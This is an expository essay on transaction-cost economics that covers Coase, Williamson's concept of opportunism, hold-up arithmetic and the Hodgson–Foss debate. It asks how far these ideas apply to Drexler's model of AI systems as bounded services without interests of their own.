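# Opportunism in transaction-cost economics and its absence among AI services

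## Why firms make or buy, and what an AI service is

Transaction-cost economics explains why a firm makes some of the things it needs and buys the rest from other firms. The British economist Ronald Coase posed its founding question in 1937. From 1971 on, the American economist Oliver Williamson developed Coase's answer into a testable theory that gave a large role to opportunism, meaning self-interested dealing that extends to deceit. Coase won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1991, and Williamson won it in 2009.

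Coase and Williamson were writing about people. AI systems now do some of the work that firms make or buy, and some researchers think of these systems as services that carry out bounded tasks for a client and have no interests of their own. If they are right, opportunism, one of Williamson's main reasons for bringing work in-house, matters much less, and the question is what other reasons remain.

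### Coase's question

Economists of the 1930s taught that prices coordinate production. Steel or labour moves to wherever it earns more, without anyone giving an order. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, pointed out that this isn't true inside a firm, where a workman moves between departments because a manager tells him to, not because relative prices have changed. He asked why organisations exist if prices can direct production without them.

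The puzzle also had a political side. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) recalled that Lenin had promised to run Russia as one big factory and that many Western economists thought this impossible. Yet managers in the West planned the work inside factories, some of them extremely large.

His answer was that using the market has costs. A buyer has to find out prices, negotiate, draw up a contract, inspect what arrives and arrange a way to settle disputes. These are transaction costs, the costs of arranging, adjusting and enforcing an exchange rather than of producing what is exchanged. A firm saves some of them by replacing many contracts with one. The employee agrees, for pay, to do what the employer directs within limits set by the contract, which leaves the rest open.

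Leaving a contract's details open matters most over long periods. A buyer who wants a service for five years cannot say which of several things he will want done in year four, and the supplier may not care much which it is. So their contract sets only the limits of the work, and the buyer fills in the details later. Coase argued that when the buyer directs the work in this way, the relationship may be what we call a firm.

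None of these costs depends on anyone being dishonest. Two honest people still have to find each other and agree on terms, and the buyer still has to inspect the goods, because honest suppliers make mistakes.

Coase gave two main reasons why one big firm does not do everything: each extra transaction may cost more to manage than the last, and a manager with more to direct puts resources to worse use. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as leaving that transaction to the market or to another firm. New technology can make firms larger or smaller. The telephone made it cheaper both to manage distant staff and to deal with distant suppliers, so whether firms grew or shrank as a result depended on which saving was larger. The same goes for any AI system that makes both managing and contracting cheaper.

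### Williamson's answer

A weakness of Coase's idea was that economists could explain any arrangement after the fact by invoking some transaction cost. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) repeats another economist's remark that the concept had a "well deserved bad name". He argued that showing a cost is large does not help unless the cost differs between making and buying. He therefore worked out how transactions differ and what each way of running them is good at, and predicted that each transaction ends up under the arrangement that handles it most cheaply.

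Williamson explains this in *Transaction cost economics*, an overview for students with the same main title as the lecture, using the example of a firm that can either make or buy a component it needs. Suppose the firm builds pumps and the component is a valve.

If a firm needs only an ordinary valve, many suppliers can make it on general-purpose machines. If one supplier raises its price, the firm buys from another, and the supplier that lost the order sells its valves to someone else, so neither side needs to know much about the other.

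Now suppose the pump needs an oddly shaped valve, and casting it takes a mould that fits nothing else. The mould is valuable as long as the two firms deal with each other, but worth little more than scrap if they stop. Asset specificity is the degree to which an investment loses value outside the relationship it was made for. It also applies to a plant that a supplier builds next door to its customer, and to skills that workers pick up by serving one buyer. Williamson's overview uses *k* for asset specificity, with *k* = 0 for the ordinary valve and *k* > 0 for the odd one.

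Specific investments change the relationship between buyer and supplier. A dozen foundries may bid for the job before anyone cuts the mould. Afterwards, the pump firm and the winning foundry are largely tied to each other, and the other eleven bidders put little competitive pressure on either. Williamson called this change from many possible partners to very few the Fundamental Transformation.

Being stuck together does harm mainly because no contract can cover everything that could happen. People have a limited ability to foresee events, solve problems and communicate, which is called bounded rationality. Williamson took this idea from Herbert Simon, one of his teachers at Carnegie, who described people as "intendedly rational, but only limitedly so". The pump firm and the foundry can write down a price and a set of dimensions, but they will probably not write down what happens if a new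 safety rule forbids the alloy, or if the pump firm's biggest customer wants twice the pressure. Every complex contract has gaps like these. Most do no damage because, as Williamson accepts, most people do what they say most of the time. He worries about the exceptions, when something large and unforeseen happens to two parties who cannot easily leave. One side may then act opportunistically, holding to the letter of the contract and pressing its advantage.

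The parties can respond to this by choosing a governance structure, the arrangement under which they run the exchange. Williamson distinguishes three. The pump firm can buy valves on the open market. It can sign a long-term contract with safeguards, such as penalties, rights to inspect the foundry's records and an agreed arbitrator, which Williamson calls a hybrid. Or it can buy the foundry. This is vertical integration, which brings a stage of production under the same ownership and authority.

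For Williamson, a buyer cannot combine the best features of a market and a firm. In a market, incentives are strong because each side keeps what it earns. The two sides have no common boss, and courts settle their disputes by applying the contract. Inside a firm, incentives are weaker, but a boss can order the new alloy immediately, without renegotiating. The boss's decision stands because courts mostly refuse to hear disputes between divisions of one company.

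Williamson argues that the pump firm cannot buy the foundry, leave it alone to earn its own profits, and step in only when that creates value, because nobody can rely on the promises behind such an arrangement. The new owner controls the accounts and can shift profits to itself, while the foundry's managers no longer own the machines and may neglect them. Ownership also brings bureaucracy. He therefore treats the firm as the last resort, after markets and hybrids have failed. The pump firm should buy ordinary valves on the market. It can buy an odd valve whose design seldom changes from a foundry under a long contract with safeguards. It should cast its own valves only when they are very specific to its pumps and the requirements keep shifting in ways that no contract can anticipate.

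Williamson counts more than 800 empirical tests of these predictions by 2006 and, citing a review of them, calls the results broadly corroborative. He is not a neutral judge of his own theory, but the number of tests shows that economists found the theory testable. Most of the tests studied how human organisations decide what to own and how to contract.

### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) proposed comprehensive AI services as an alternative to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Much of the AI safety literature had assumed that very capable AI would arrive as an AGI, a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals in the world.

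Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another piece of software. His standard example is translation, where the job ends once the system has produced the translated text. A good translator may need to know a lot of chemistry and history to get a sentence right, but that knowledge does not widen the task. Drexler argues that such a system need not have any aims beyond its task.

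He also separates development from use. A person learns on the job, so doing the work and getting better at it are one process. A released AI system can be fixed software that does not change while it runs. Its developers collect data from thousands of copies, train an improved version elsewhere, test it and release it. The translator therefore contains no machinery for redesigning itself, whereas in the AGI picture one agent contains both that machinery and the thing it improves.

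If each service is narrow, general ability has to come from combining services. Drexler expects broad services to call on narrower ones, with some services only coordinating others. He compares the set of all possible tasks to a floor and each service to a tile that covers part of it. Similar tasks lie close together, so the system sends a new request to the nearest tile or, if the request lands in a gap, to a service that builds new services. He suggests that software could do the matching by representing tasks and services as lists of numbers and finding the closest pair, much as an online shop matches a search to a product. Once the services that build services are good enough, he argues, the collection as a whole can do anything an AGI could. He uses "comprehensive" to mean what "general" means in AGI.

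A composed system is a group of AI services or agents that divide a task and pass results to one another. Drexler expects this division to last, for the same reasons that companies have departments. Organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations have little to do with one another from day to day, so merging them into one worker would bring little benefit.

He wrote most of this between late 2016 and late 2018, when a program that recognised faces could not translate a sentence, and he could fairly say that generality was a challenge and not a default. That part is now out of date, because a single model can translate, write software and read an engineering drawing. A developer who wants one agent to do many jobs can have it, so the case for dividing the work has to rest on the advantages of dividing it.

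### Two meanings of integration

Someone who asks whether AI will be "integrated" may be asking about ownership or about the number of agents, and the two questions can have different answers.

Williamson defines a firm's boundary by ownership and authority. Coase had already defined integration as bringing transactions that separate businesses used to carry out on a market under one authority. The number of workers is irrelevant. If the pump firm buys the foundry, the same people cast the same valves at the same furnaces, but the pump firm can now tell them to change the alloy.

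The other boundary runs between agents. Bundling here means giving one agent capabilities that a designer could have spread over several services. It concerns which agents do the work, regardless of who owns them.

Coase found a similar confusion in the work of the economist Maurice Dobb, who argued that the division of labour gives rise to firms because specialists need something to coordinate them. Coase replied that prices can coordinate specialists too. You cannot infer how many owners there will be from how finely people divide the work, or the reverse.

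Suppose the pump firm wants AI to design the valve. The job has three parts: drawing the valve, calculating whether it will hold the pressure, and checking the result against the safety code. The firm can run the AI itself or buy the work from outside, and either way it can use one agent or several.

| | One agent does all three jobs | Several agents divide the jobs |
|---|---|---|
| **The pump firm runs the AI itself** | A single agent under the firm's control draws, calculates and checks | The firm's own drawing, calculating and checking services pass results to one another |
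| **The pump firm buys the work** | The firm hires one general agent from an AI company | The firm buys drawing, calculation and checking from three different companies |

By Williamson's measure, the pump firm that runs all three services itself is completely integrated, even though no agent does more than a third of the job. Its managers can rewrite any service's instructions, read its records or replace it overnight without anyone's consent. The firm therefore gets any benefit of being able to give orders without combining the tasks in one agent.

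The pump firm that hires one general agent is in the reverse position. It has bought the whole design on the market, but a single agent does all of it. A company that sells "valve design" as a single service may also have twenty agents working on it. Corporations were already selling AI as a service to other corporations when Drexler wrote, and the buyer may be unable to tell how many agents produced the result.

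It is also not always obvious what counts as one agent. Drexler describes a translation system in which one component sends fragments of a sentence to a few small networks, chosen from a pool of thousands with different specialities. Most people would call that one system. A workable test is whether one part has to specify a task to another in a message and then decide whether to trust the result. By that test, the translator is one agent and the three valve services are separate agents. Some cases will fall in between, as they do for firms. Coase admitted that no clear line separates a firm from a contract in which the buyer does some directing.

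The distinction limits what anyone can borrow from Williamson. His 800 tests are about owning and contracting, and they are not evidence that one agent does better than three. His way of asking the question does carry over. Each time the drawing service hands its work to the calculating service, something like a transaction takes place, and it may go well or badly. Between two firms, a gap in the instructions is dangerous partly because the other side may exploit it. Services that have no self-interest won't exploit the gap, but the calculating service may still assume the wrong alloy. What still favours bundling in that case?

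## What opportunism means and what it does in Williamson's theory

Williamson defined opportunism in *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975) as "self-interest seeking with guile". He wrote there that economic man is "much more subtle and devious" than the usual assumption of self-interest suggests, a line Hodgson quotes in *Opportunism is not the only reason why firms exist* (2004).

Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, counted lying, stealing and cheating as opportunism, but he thought subtler deceit was more common, such as telling the other side only part of what it needs to know. A foundry might do this before signing a contract by keeping quiet about an alloy it has never managed to cast. After signing, it might falsely blame a late delivery on a furnace breakdown. Williamson (1993), in *Opportunism and its Critics*, added keeping to the letter of an agreement while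 violating its spirit, and deliberately provoking a breach of contract. The first of these can be done without saying anything false, so "guile" covers more than lies.

In his 1985 book, Williamson ranked kinds of self-interest by strength, with opportunism as the strongest and simple self-interest below it. A simply self-interested foundry drives as hard a bargain as it can when it signs, but afterwards it answers questions truthfully, reports accurately when circumstances change, and does what it agreed to do. Williamson thought most economists had assumed until about 1970 that people were self-interested in this way, and he liked the economist Peter Diamond's description of the people in standard models, who "do not embezzle funds, they do not rob banks".

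The weakest kind is obedience, the absence of self-interest. The usual example is officials who carry out a central plan because they fully share its aims. Williamson thought it unrealistic to expect this of people. He remarked that robots are obedient without social conditioning, though only "within a limited range of responsiveness". An AI service as Drexler describes it, with no aims beyond its task, would belong here and not under simple self-interest.

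### Moral hazard, adverse selection and shirking

Williamson's opportunism includes two kinds of behaviour that economists had already named, using terms from insurance. Adverse selection arises before the contract, when people who know they are bad risks don't say so and the insurer can't tell them from good risks. Moral hazard arises afterwards, because people who have insurance may take less care to avoid a loss.

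Williamson had a historical reason for not extending "moral hazard" to cover all opportunism. The economist Frank Knight had used the term in 1921 for a problem that affects economic organisation in general, but readers took it for a technical term from insurance and passed over it. Williamson suspected that a plainer word would have caught their attention. He conceded that "opportunism" and "moral hazard" would be interchangeable if everyone who said "moral hazard" had the full range of lying, disguising and misleading in mind.

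His complaint about shirking has more substance. Shirking means working less hard than one agreed to, and economists usually analyse it with a model of an employer and an employee, such as a travelling salesman. The salesman's output is *X* = *X*(*e*, *θ*), where *e* is his effort and *θ* is luck. The employer sees only the sales, so if they are low, only the salesman knows whether he was lazy or unlucky. The employer can pay him a larger share of what he sells, which gives him more reason to work but also makes his income riskier, so he wants more pay to compensate. The employer has to find the best share.

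Williamson thought this model useful for sales forces but much too narrow for a theory of firms. In it, the parties settle everything when they set the pay, so nothing unforeseen can happen later. Laziness is also only one way to serve oneself at a company's expense. A manager may work very hard at building an empire, protecting his job or collecting perks. Williamson quotes the economist Oliver Hart, who argues that pay for performance does little to restrain such a manager because the bonus would have to be enormous to make up for the power he would give up.

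### Why a few dishonest partners are enough

Williamson's theory does not require most people to cheat. In 1985 he assumed only that some people are opportunistic some of the time, and that it is rarely clear beforehand who they are. He had written in a 1979 footnote, though, which Hodgson quotes, that most of the less opportunistic "have their price".

A few cheats can affect every contract because nobody can pick them out. Suppose one foundry in twenty would exploit a gap in its contract, at a cost of 100 to the pump firm. The pump firm doesn't know which one, so it faces an expected loss of 5 on each contract. A safeguard that costs 3 is therefore worth having in all twenty, even though nineteen foundries would never cheat. If dishonest foundries were easy to recognise, the pump firm could avoid them and need no safeguards.

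Williamson says we see so little opportunism because most people have learned to behave decently, and because contracts and firms hold the others in check. This makes his assumption hard to test by counting cheats, since cheating would be rare whether people were honest or were dishonest but restrained by safeguards.

Williamson thought groups that rely on good intentions are fragile for the same reason. A cooperative whose members rely on trust alone does well until a few people join who take more than they give. To survive, it has to screen new members and penalise those who abuse the arrangement. He concluded that the two sides should arrange things beforehand so that neither gains by breaking its word, for instance by agreeing a payment that the pump firm owes if it drops the foundry early. Machiavelli had advised a prince to break his word when keeping it would hurt him, which Williamson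 called a primitive response.

### A hold-up in numbers

A hold-up is a renegotiation of terms after the other side has made an investment it cannot use elsewhere. Suppose the foundry must spend 100 to produce a batch of the odd valves. The batch is worth 140 to the pump firm and 30 to anyone else. Producing it creates a surplus of 40, so both firms could come out ahead.

Now suppose they don't set the price until the valves are ready. By then the foundry has spent its 100 and can't get it back. The valves are worth 140 if the two firms reach a deal and 30 if the foundry has to sell them elsewhere, so the firms have 110 to divide. An equal split gives each of them 55, which leaves the foundry with 30 + 55 = 85, or 15 less than it spent. A foundry that expects this won't make the valves, and the surplus of 40 is lost.

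The same sum works for any numbers. If the valves are worth *v* to the buyer and *r* to anyone else, an equal split gives the foundry

*r* + ½(*v* − *r*) = ½(*v* + *r*).

The foundry invests only if what it expects to get from the bargaining at least covers its cost *c*. With *v* = 140 and *c* = 100, this requires *r* to be at least 60. So the foundry still makes valves that are somewhat specific to the pump firm, but not ones that are very specific to it. The pump firm loses too. It would have gained 55 from the bargaining, but the foundry expects this and doesn't invest, so the pump firm gains nothing.

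One remedy is to fix the price before the foundry starts work. At 120, each side makes 20, and the deal works if nothing changes. But suppose that after the foundry has spent its 100, the pump firm's main customer asks for twice the pressure. The valves as specified are now worth only 30, even to the pump firm. Reinforcing them would cost the foundry another 10 and restore their value to 140.

The contract doesn't mention reinforcement. It obliges the pump firm to pay 120 for the valves as specified, which would mean a loss of 90. Reinforcement adds 110 of value and costs the foundry 10, so there is a gain of 100 to bargain over. The foundry gets half of that gain by charging 60. The pump firm pays 180 altogether for valves worth 140 and loses 40. A pump firm that foresees this may not want to sign at a fixed price either.

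A change can also favour the buyer. If the new requirement lets the pump firm out of the contract, the two sides bargain from scratch over the same gain of 100. After paying for the reinforcement, the foundry is left with 30 + 50 = 80, which is 20 less than it spent on the valves. If the foundry expects this to happen with one contract in five, it needs a price *p* such that ⅘*p* + ⅕ × 80 = 100 to break even, so *p* = 105. If a safeguard ruled out the hold-up, so that the pump firm always paid the agreed price plus the cost of any reinforcement, the foundry could accept 100. Williamson describes exchanges by their price, hazards and safeguards, and argues that the parties settle all three together.

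Williamson notes that if circumstances never changed, a court could hold both sides to the original terms. Enforcement gets hard once one side needs a change, or can plausibly claim to need one. Deceit makes this worse. The foundry may say that reinforcement costs 90, and the pump firm, unable to check, may give up on a change that would have helped them both. Or the foundry may notice a better design and keep quiet because it expects the haggling to use up the gain. Williamson (2002), in *The Theory of the Firm as Governance Structure*, lists the results as refusals to cooperate, poor adaptation and demands for renegotiation.

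But nobody lied in the example above. Both firms knew every figure, and each took what its position allowed. The best-known economic treatments of the problem work the same way, according to *Does Transaction Cost Economics Need Opportunism?* (2006), a post on the blog Organizations and Markets. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian (1978) wrote about the part of an investment's value that a trading partner can seize, which is the 110 in the example. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) developed a theory of ownership. The post describes both papers as relying on ordinary self-interest rather than a separate concept of opportunism, though Klein, Crawford and Alchian do call the behaviour opportunistic. It concludes that the basic hold-up theory can do without opportunism today, but could not when Williamson published his 1975 book.

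Removing deceit therefore doesn't remove hold-up, so two truthful firms can still fail to get the valves made. The valves will be made only if the stronger side doesn't want the extra money, or has promised not to take it and reliably keeps such promises.

### Dropping one assumption at a time

The pump firm and the foundry run into trouble because they can't foresee everything, they may behave opportunistically, and they have made an investment specific to their relationship. In the 1985 book Williamson asked what would happen if one of these three conditions were missing. He assumed throughout that the future is uncertain, because he found the subject fairly uninteresting otherwise.

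| Bounded rationality | Opportunism | Asset specificity | How the parties run the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | present | present | Planning |
| present | absent | present | Promise |
| present | present | absent | Competition |
| present | present | present | Governance |

Planning would be enough if people could foresee everything. On the day they sign, the pump firm and the foundry could write down a price for every alloy and every pressure. They might still lie about things only they know, such as the foundry's costs, so the terms would have to give each side a reason to tell the truth. Economists call the study of such contracts mechanism design. These contracts are hard to work out, but once written they leave no gap for either side to exploit.

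Competition is enough if the valve is ordinary. The contract may have gaps and the foundry may be dishonest, but the pump firm can take its next order elsewhere, and courts deal with outright fraud. Williamson relies on the courts more than he can justify. He admits in a footnote that it is "plainly gratuitous" to assume courts work well when people are both short-sighted and dishonest.

If nobody is opportunistic, promises are enough. The contract still has gaps and the parties still can't easily leave each other, but each can rely on the other's word. Governance, such as a long contract with an arbitrator or one firm buying the other, has a purpose only when plans are incomplete, promises are unreliable, and neither side can leave cheaply. Williamson's theory is about this situation.

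If all three conditions are necessary, removing opportunism is as effective as removing either of the others. But the table rests on reasoning rather than empirical evidence. The hundreds of empirical tests of the theory compare transactions that differ in things like asset specificity. They can't compare people who might cheat with people who never would, because there is no economy of people who never would to study. The table also treats each condition as either present or absent, though all three come in degrees.

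### The general clause

The case for promise rests on what Williamson calls a general clause, a promise to disclose everything relevant and cooperate whenever the contract has a gap. The argument in Williamson's 1985 book, which he repeated in 1993, goes like this:

1. People can't foresee everything, so every complex contract has gaps.
2. When they sign, the parties can add a general clause. Each agrees to disclose all relevant information, to cooperate in whatever brings the two of them the most profit together, and to divide the gains in a ratio they fix there and then.
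3. Parties who are not opportunistic keep this promise without anyone forcing them to.
4. So when a gap appears, they tell each other the facts, choose the best adjustment and divide the gain without a dispute.
5. The reason to replace a contract with common ownership was that an owner can make such adjustments without renegotiating.
6. So without opportunism there is no reason to replace the contract.

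In the valve example, the pump firm would tell the foundry about the new pressure, and the foundry would truthfully say that reinforcement will cost 10. The valves would then cost 110 and be worth 140, leaving a joint profit of 30. If the firms had agreed to split the profit equally, each would make 15 and the price would be 125.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that honest parties will keep the promise. Williamson says that such a promise is easy to make, and he quotes Thomas Hobbes's view that words are too weak to hold people to their agreements. No court could enforce the clause, because a judge would have to know what the best adjustment was and whether someone had withheld a relevant fact.

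Keeping the promise also takes more than truthfulness. Without the clause, the foundry could have charged 180 without lying, but under the clause it accepts 125, giving up 55 only because it promised to. Williamson includes this kind of promise-keeping in what he calls simple self-interest. As Klein, Crawford and Alchian use the term self-interest, the foundry would take the 55. So "without opportunism" could mean only that nobody lies, in which case hold-up survives and the general clause is worthless. Or it could mean that people also keep open-ended promises at their own expense, in which case the clause prevents hold-up.

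On this second meaning, Williamson concluded in 1993, "But for opportunism, most forms of complex contracting and hierarchy vanish." In 1999 he went further, writing in a passage Hodgson quotes at length that the differences between firms and markets in incentives, control and law "all vanish if opportunism is zeroed out". Incentives would be the same everywhere, because everybody would have accepted the same clause and be pursuing the same goal. If a private firm found a better way of working, a public agency or a set of independent traders would adopt it too. Different bodies of law would serve no purpose, because people would never fight over the gains.

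In the 1999 version, it makes no difference whether the pump firm owns the foundry, while in the 1985 book firms use market contracts everywhere. The two accounts are consistent because Williamson treats ownership as a last resort. He starts from market exchange and asks what would justify leaving it, so when the market and ownership do equally well, he chooses the market.

In the 1985 book, Williamson compares an economy of honest people with limited foresight to one of dishonest people who foresee everything, and he expects the honest economy to perform worse. Its members would overlook some improvements and discover some of their mistakes too late. The critical point, he writes in a footnote, is that common ownership would not help them. A foundry that misreads a drawing would have misread it even if the pump firm had owned the foundry.

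The footnote gives some support for it. Williamson argues that honest parties will give each decision to whoever is best placed to make it, and will swap roles when that is worthwhile, regardless of who owns what. On that reasoning, if a boss would have caught the misreading, two honest firms could appoint someone to do the boss's job under their contract. They would have to realise that they needed such a person and explain the work to him. Williamson assumes that people can do this as well under a contract as within a firm, and Hodgson denies this.

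## The dispute over firms without opportunism

### From intention to result

Geoffrey Hodgson, a British economist, objects that work between two people can go wrong for several reasons, and Williamson built his explanation of firms on only one of them, opportunism. Hodgson is objecting to Williamson's logic and takes no position on how often people cheat.

Hodgson traces a single instruction from the principal, who gives it, to the agent, who carries it out. The principal intends something (X1) and puts it into words (X2). The agent interprets the words in her own way (X3) and decides how to respond (X4). What she then does may match another instruction (X5) that nobody gave. Here is how each step could go wrong if the pump firm is the principal, the foundry is the agent and both are honest.

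| Move | What happens | How it can go wrong without deceit |
|---|---|---|
| X1 → X2 | The pump firm writes down what it wants | It leaves out the alloy, which seems too obvious to mention |
| X2 → X3 | The foundry reads the order | "Standard finish" means something different in its trade |
| X3 → X4 | The foundry decides what to do | It thinks the wall is dangerously thin and makes it thicker |
| X4 → X5 | The foundry casts the valve | The metal shrinks more than it expected |

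Opportunism is possible only at the third move, where the agent knowingly departs from the instruction as she understood it. Even there she may have other motives, such as finding the instruction racist or thinking it contradicts the company's published strategy.

The other three moves can go wrong without any motive. Hodgson tells of a British relative who worked as a personal assistant at an American company. She brought her boss a one-page document, and he told her to "post it". He meant that she should put it up on the company notice board, but she thought he wanted her to mail it to the person it was addressed to. Hodgson blames the mistake partly on a skimpy instruction and partly on the difference between British and American English.

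This is a problem for the general clause. The assistant could have promised to disclose everything relevant and kept her promise, but the misunderstanding would have remained because neither she nor her boss knew about it. The promise helps only with gaps that at least one side can see.

A longer instruction leaves less to guess but takes more time to write, so at some point the principal stops adding detail. Hodgson adds, citing Wittgenstein and Quine, that words get their meaning from other words. Two honest people could therefore read the same contract differently even if it covered every contingency, and somebody would still have to check the work. Some knowledge can't be put into words. And a principal who lacks the agent's skill may not know enough to give detailed orders or judge the work.

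### Costs that survive and costs that differ

The chain shows that honest people would still bear the costs of stating, reading and checking. Hodgson's explanation of why firms exist also requires these costs to be lower inside a firm than between firms. His example doesn't show this, because the boss and the assistant already worked for the same company. An American secretarial agency hired by the hour would probably have got it right.

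Hodgson suggests that a firm can build a common culture in which people share aims and understand each other's terms, and that this may be a major reason why firms exist. But he grants that markets and networks might also correct misunderstandings, perhaps depending on how long people have dealt with one another. He says this is a separate issue that doesn't affect his argument. That is fair for his advice to managers, since a manager who thinks only about cheating will neglect misunderstandings even if markets handle them better. But the claim in his title, that firms exist for reasons besides opportunism, depends on whether firms correct misunderstandings better than markets and networks do.

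If the foundry misreads one drawing in ten and each misreading costs 100, the expected loss is 10 a drawing. If the pump firm buys the foundry and the foundry still misreads one in ten, the loss was no reason to buy it. If the rate falls to one in twenty because the designers and casters now work side by side, the purchase saves 5 a drawing, which the pump firm must weigh against the cost of extra bureaucracy. It should also ask whether stationing an engineer at the foundry under a contract would have saved the same 5.

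Hodgson writes that a critic would have to show that problems of miscommunication "do not and cannot exist in reality". That standard is too strict, because a critic can accept every error in Hodgson's chain and still ask, as Williamson would, whether those errors cost less when the firm makes something itself than when it buys it.

Before making his argument, Hodgson also sets aside parties who have exactly the same objective and know it. He says in a footnote that they might need only to consult each other or let one of them decide. This omission is odd, because Williamson had this case in mind and three of the four moves don't depend on anyone's aims. The assistant would still have misunderstood her boss if they had wanted exactly the same things.

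Williamson and Hodgson are partly describing different kinds of people. Williamson's honest parties have agreed on a joint goal and stick to it, while Hodgson's tell the truth but want different things, so they may still haggle and delay. An AI service with no aims beyond its task would be closer to Williamson's parties, although it could still misread an instruction.

The chain also understates the opportunities for deceit, because it assumes that the principal is honest and ends with the result. A pump firm that exaggerates its customer's demands in the order is lying at X2. A foundry that blames a late delivery on a furnace breakdown that never happened is lying after X5. This doesn't weaken Hodgson's main point, because the honest errors remain.

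Hodgson advises managers to be educators as well as gendarmes. He argues that a manager who expects cheating adds supervision and rules. Employees notice the distrust and talk less openly about problems, so misunderstandings are more likely to go uncorrected. If he is right, guarding against deceit causes some of the cost of misunderstanding, and that cost would fall if firms didn't need to guard against deceit.

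### Taking orders by contract

Eight years before Hodgson's article, Conner and Prahalad (1996) claimed in *A Resource-Based Theory of the Firm* that firms would exist even if nobody were opportunistic. They assumed that people are boundedly rational but not opportunistic. They argued that people apply different knowledge to their work within a firm than when they trade under contract, and that this difference can matter more than opportunism.

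In *On the Opportunism-Independent Theory of the Firm*, Love describes one of the effects such theories rely on, in which an employee acts on the manager's judgement instead of his own. The economist Harold Demsetz had made a similar point in 1988, when he wrote that "direction substitutes for education". A pump engineer who has seen thirty years of failures can tell the foundry in one sentence to make the neck of the valve thicker, but teaching the foundry all the knowledge behind that instruction might take a year.

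The Danish economist Nicolai Foss (1996) replied to Conner and Prahalad the same year in *More Critical Comments on Knowledge-Based Theories of the Firm*, objecting that they had equated the firm with the employment contract and neglected the ownership of assets. The objection matters because an agreement to take orders is itself a contract, and honest people keep their contracts. The foundry could promise to follow the engineer's directions and still own its furnaces.

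In *The Theory of the Firm and Its Critics* (2005), Foss and Peter Klein later used this kind of reasoning against Bruce Kogut and Udo Zander, who had argued that firms exist because they give people a shared context that markets can't. Foss and Klein replied that honest people could "simply meet under the same factory roof", each owning some of the machines or renting them from the others, and develop the same shared ways of working.

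Whether this defeats Conner and Prahalad depends on what counts as a firm. If long-term direction by the buyer is enough, as Coase suggested in 1937, then a foundry that takes the engineer's orders has become part of the pump firm, and firms exist without opportunism. But Foss thinks a theory of the firm also has to explain why firms own assets, and an honest foundry can take orders without selling its assets.

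Love looks for an explanation of ownership that doesn't rely on opportunism. He cites Demsetz's view that an asset should go to whoever knows enough to set the goals and monitor the work. He also cites Bengt Holmström, who argued that a firm that owns all the machines can move people among them more freely. But honest owners could agree to both by contract. Love concludes that economists have made too much of ownership.

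Demsetz also imagined a world in which everyone is honourable and nothing unexpected happens. He argued that people there would still integrate vertically, because any activity can be endlessly divided into smaller ones. A man who drills a hole and then threads it has combined two stages of production. That is true, but it concerns bundling tasks and not ownership, since the same man could do both jobs whether he owned the drill, rented it or worked for its owner.

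Foss also made a stronger claim, which Love quotes, that the notion of contract is "hard to rationalize" without opportunism. Love replies that contracts also tell people what to do when something unforeseen happens, and clear up factual misunderstandings. He draws on John Finch's study of Britain's offshore oil and gas industry, where companies that explore for oil hire engineering contractors. People in the industry know so much that they are hard to deceive, yet they still write contracts, partly to encourage new technical solutions and to pass skills from one company to the other. This is good evidence that contracts do more than prevent cheating, but it doesn't support the case for common ownership, since these companies worked together under contract.

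### Honest disagreement

The economist Richard Langlois gives a better reason for honest people to merge. As Love summarises his argument, two parties who trust each other in almost every respect may hold such different views of an uncertain future that only joint ownership can reconcile them.

Suppose the pump firm thinks that high-pressure pumps are the future and wants the foundry to replace its furnaces, but the foundry thinks demand for those pumps will soon fade. Both have promised to maximize their joint profit, and each believes it is keeping that promise. Disclosing all their information may not settle the matter, because they can draw different conclusions from the same figures, and an arbitrator doesn't know the future either.

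A sale would settle the disagreement. The foundry's owners expect little from the plan, so they would accept a price the pump firm considers low, and neither side would have to persuade the other. Williamson could answer that the foundry might agree by contract to let the pump firm decide, in return for compensation if the plan failed. But the two would then have to agree on the compensation while disagreeing about how likely the plan was to fail. Ownership therefore has a real advantage even if nobody lies, but that advantage requires two parties who each own something and have their own opinion of what it is worth.

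Foss also accepts that knowledge can affect what a firm does for itself. In *Capabilities and the Theory of the Firm* (1996), he wrote that economists can't say much about why firms exist without assuming something like opportunism or moral hazard, together with property rights and unequal information, but he also argued that production knowledge helps determine where a firm's boundaries lie. Foss and Klein likewise grant that exchanging knowledge may involve communication costs that don't arise from conflicting incentives.

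Langlois uses the term "dynamic transaction costs" for costs such as those of finding partners and teaching suppliers what one needs. If no foundry understands the unusual valve a pump firm needs, the firm may find it cheaper to cast the valve itself than to teach someone else. This is a reason to make rather than buy even when everyone is honest, but it depends on the firm's own people already having the knowledge. If they don't, and the firm has to buy a foundry that has never cast such a valve, it still has to teach the foundry's workers.

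### Coase's doubt and Williamson's rejoinder

Hodgson reports that by 1988 Coase had become convinced that opportunism was not a general problem and should not be part of any general theory of the firm. In Love's account, Coase thought that opportunism could worsen the problems of coordinating through a market but didn't create them. He believed that long-term contracts usually coped with specific investments, and that the market itself did much to restrain opportunism.

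Williamson thought theories without opportunism were naive. In 1993 he called them "King Canute economics", after the legendary king who ordered the tide to stop. His main examples were plans for socialism. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange called bureaucracy the real danger of socialism, but he left the subject to sociologists and continued his technical argument about prices. In 1989 the economist D. M. Nuti proposed financial markets for a "successfully reformed" socialist economy and described the reform itself in two sentences. Williamson replied that the proposal worked only if state agencies could be trusted not to abuse their powers.

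He similarly complained that economists who compared worker-run firms with ordinary companies purely as ways of combining labour and machines had missed a cost of raising money. Shareholders in an ordinary company can, in the worst case, vote out the board. If a worker-run firm denies investors that power, they have less protection against mismanagement and will charge more for their money.

These are good examples of people designing institutions for humans and forgetting that some will abuse them. They don't answer Hodgson, who assumes honesty to find out which problems remain. Williamson accepted leaving opportunism out as a simplification, provided the analyst did it knowingly and later asked what difference it made. He also praised work that relied on bounded rationality alone, including team theory, which studies how people with a common goal but different information should coordinate.

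The charge of naivety also applies less clearly to an agent that has no interests. If someone could show that such an agent lacks opportunism, a theory that left opportunism out would describe it correctly.

### General Motors and Fisher Body

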